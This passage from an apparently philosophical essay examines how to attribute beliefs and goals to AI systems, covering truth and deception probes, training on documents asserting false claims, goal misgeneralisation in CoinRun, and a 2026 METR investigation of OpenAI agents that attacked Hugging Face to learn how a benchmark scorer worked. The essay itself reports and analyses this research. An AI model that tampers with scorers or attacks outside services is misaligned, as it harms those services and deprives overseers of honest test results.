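They showed that this also happens in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each film review, the probe could learn to sort the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were favourable. When the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe could learn to report her opinion, which would make it uncomfortably similar to the human simulator.

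Other probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. In the same year, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes could fail on simple negations. A probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" might do badly on ones like "Paris is not in France". In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained this failure by finding two directions in the activations. One tracked truth in general, and the other tracked truth for affirmative statements but reversed for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't separate the two. Using both kinds of statement, they reached about 94% accuracy.

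High accuracy still doesn't show that a probe detects more than what the model is about to say. Alex Mallen and colleagues separated the correct answer from the model's output by training models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They scored models and probes by the chance of ranking a true statement above a false one. In Bob contexts, their best probe recovered 89% of the difference between the models' Alice and Bob scores. For example, if a model's own answers scored 0.9 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob, the probe would score about 0.85 for Bob. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, the figure was 75%.

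This is good evidence that the models kept information they didn't put in their answers. However, their training had taught them when to be wrong, and a model without such training might not keep that information so separate from its answers.

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect deceptive answers. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The tests relied on fictional scenarios, so Smith and colleagues' worry about role-play applies, and these figures may partly measure how well the probe recognises that the model is playing a deceptive character.

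Stefan Schouten and colleagues found that context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed a truth probe's output for that statement. But when they moved the activations for a premise along the probe's direction, the activations for a statement that followed from the premise tended to move too. The models therefore seem to use something that these probes detect, even though the probes also pick up other things.

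Stewart Slocum and colleagues tried to give models new beliefs by training them on documents that treated a false claim as fact. They then tested whether a model relied on the claim in related questions, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether probes of its activations gave similar results for the claim and for ordinary facts. The training often worked, but less well when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. Smith and colleagues conclude from this study that researchers can't assume a model believes something because they trained it to, so they have to check in the same ways as for any other model.

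Truth probes also have the vault problem. People choose the labels, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects what people would accept as true can score equally well in training. The test on harder questions helps because the researchers knew the answers, but it can't cover questions nobody can answer.

### Four marks of belief

With people, economists have a way to find out what someone believes without looking inside her head. They pay her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if she gives a claim a probability of *x* and it turns out to be true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it turns out to be false. If she really thinks the probability is 0.7, she can expect 79 cents for saying 0.7 and only 70 cents for saying 1, so it pays to be honest. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this won't work for a language model, which can't receive the money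 and may not want it. They suggest looking inside the model instead, for a tag that marks sentences as true or false, and give four criteria for counting it as belief-like:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answers, its tags mostly match the truth.
- Coherence: the tags fit together logically, so that a model that tags a sentence as true tags its negation as false.
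- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way in different subjects, so that a probe developed on geography also works on chemistry.
- Use: the model relies on the tags in deciding what to output.

A tag can meet each criterion more or less fully. The probe results show why meeting only one isn't enough. Contrast-consistent search looks for a kind of coherence that an irrelevant word can produce. The probes that failed on negations had been accurate on the statements they were trained on.

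These criteria don't require fully determinate content. A state that marked sentences as *accepted by well-informed people* instead of *true* could do very well on all four, since the two nearly always coincide. The difference wouldn't matter for most questions about geography, but in the vault it could mean that the owner loses the diamond. To find out which one the state marks, researchers have to test the model on questions where well-informed people are wrong.

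Herrmann and Levinstein also require that a belief-like representation be useful to the people studying the model. Egan could welcome this, since it makes attributing belief depend partly on our interests. A realist would probably want to separate being useful to researchers from playing the role of belief, because a state that played that role perfectly might be too complicated for anyone to measure.

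When we say that a model believes something, much of what we mean is about how it would behave in other conditions, such as if we reworded a question or changed the tag. If two descriptions of the belief imply the same behavior in all such conditions, no experiment that varies the conditions can show which is right, though a realist about content may still think that one of them is.

### The agent that ran past the coin

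Goals raise a similar problem. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin, but the goals "reach the coin" and "go right" fitted its training equally well.

The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still handled the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in even a few per cent of the training levels made this failure much less common.

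Friedl and colleagues describe cases like this in general terms. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. An agent's goal misgeneralises if it performs optimally on the training objective during training, but in new situations performs very badly on that objective and optimally on another.

The training was ambiguous, but it doesn't follow that anything about the trained agent was indeterminate. Before anyone moved the coin, it was already true that the agent would run past it. But this doesn't settle what the agent wanted, just as the frog's predictable response to a rolling pellet doesn't settle what its state represents. We could say that the CoinRun agent wanted to go right and succeeded, or that it wanted the coin, wrongly believed the coin was at the end, and failed. As with a language model, we would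 have to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same behaviour.

Friedl and colleagues' definition favours the first description, since it counts the agent as capable if its behaviour is best for some other objective. Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet, because any behaviour, including falling into a pit, is best for an objective that gives every action the same score. We need to restrict which objectives count as goals.

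### Is a goal a state or a pattern?

One possible restriction is that a goal must help us predict what an agent does. In 2024 Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure based on this idea. For a single choice among *n* options, it comes to:

max_β E[log₂ P_β(choice)] + log₂ *n*

P_β is the probability of the agent's choice if the agent tends to pick options that serve the goal, and β is the strength of this tendency. E is the average over the agent's choices, and we use the β that predicts them best. The result is zero if the goal predicts the choices no better than random guessing.

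Imagine a version of CoinRun in which the agent only chooses between left and right. If the coin is always on the right and the agent always goes right, both "reach the coin" and "go right" predict its choices perfectly and score one bit. If the coin is instead on the left half the time and the agent still always goes right, "go right" scores one bit and "reach the coin" scores zero.

The measure makes clear what it means to say that the agent's goal is to go right, without assuming that anything inside the agent represents that goal. But researchers can only use it to compare goals they have already listed. "Reach the far wall" would also score one bit until someone built a level with the far wall somewhere else. A very abstract goal may not help at all. Smith and colleagues consider "reduce training loss" as a goal for language models, and compare it to saying that every animal's goal is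 to maximise its genetic fitness, which we don't expect animals to think about.

In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities in pursuit of a goal. They tested each ability a task required separately, then compared how well a model did on the whole task with how well it should have done given those abilities. Most models did worse than their abilities allowed. This comparison helps to distinguish a model that can't do something from one that doesn't fully try, but it doesn't show what goals a model has of its own, because the researchers assigned the goals.

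Realists about goals think that a goal is a state inside an agent that represents an outcome and directs the agent towards it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2024 that talk of goals is a way to summarise patterns of behaviour. They were criticising an argument that advanced AI systems will probably deceive their developers. According to this argument, many possible goals would lead a system to behave well in training for ulterior purposes, while few match what the developers want, so a system that behaves well in training probably has a goal of the first kind. Belrose and Pope object that this treats goals as separate things that training selects and puts into the system.

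This is a reasonable objection to counting goals, but it doesn't remove the danger the argument is about. A system can generalise badly, as the CoinRun agent did, whether or not it has an internal goal. How likely this is depends on how training works, and the results with mixed levels are better evidence about that than a count of possible goals.

Some evidence also supports realism. In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels, or groups of units, whose activity tracked the cheese's location, and they could often make the agent head for a different place by changing this activity. The activity could therefore direct the agent to its target through different mazes, which is close to what Ward requires of a directive representation. However, the agent sometimes ignored the cheese and headed for the top right-hand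 corner, near where the cheese had been in training. Its behaviour depended on the situation, and neither "find the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully captures it.

Egan could accept that these channels exist and that they steer the agent, while treating "the cheese's location" as a gloss. Someone who wants to control the agent would run the same experiments on her view as on the realist's. The two views differ over whether the agent makes a mistake by its own standards when it goes to the corner, and this disagreement can't be stated as a claim about where the agent would go in other mazes.

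### What moved OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a cybersecurity benchmark. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

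The judgement is based on the agents' messages to each other and on their chains of thought, the text in which they reasoned before acting. It also fits their situation, since they had already found a way to produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't included such a check.

We can restate most of this attribution as claims about what the agents would have done in other conditions. If they had learned that there was no check, they would have submitted their answers and had much less reason to attack. If they had expected to find only answers at Hugging Face, they would have been less interested in it, whereas agents that wanted to steal answers would have been more interested. METR couldn't test these predictions on the main model involved, because the investigators couldn't query it. METR's claim about motive is therefore weaker than Langosco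 and colleagues' claim about the CoinRun agent, though the agents' own reasoning is a kind of evidence that a video-game agent can't provide.

The goal is also less specific than it may appear. An agent trying to learn about the scorer might want to pass its own task or to help the other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments that gave the group useful information, which suggests they weren't acting only for their own scores. But other agents often recruited volunteers who had little of their budget left, and one recruiter argued in a message that the volunteer's score was already lost. It would be more revealing to see whether an agent with a good chance of passing also volunteered.

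OpenAI doesn't need to choose between these descriptions to see that it should keep agents from tampering with scorers. The choice matters more for agents used outside tests. Agents that act this way only to pass a test may behave well when nobody is scoring them, but agents that tend to get around any obstacle to finishing a task may still behave badly. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would do something more harmful in different circumstances. To find out, researchers would have to vary those circumstances, but they wouldn't first have to decide whether the agents really had the goal of understanding the scorer.
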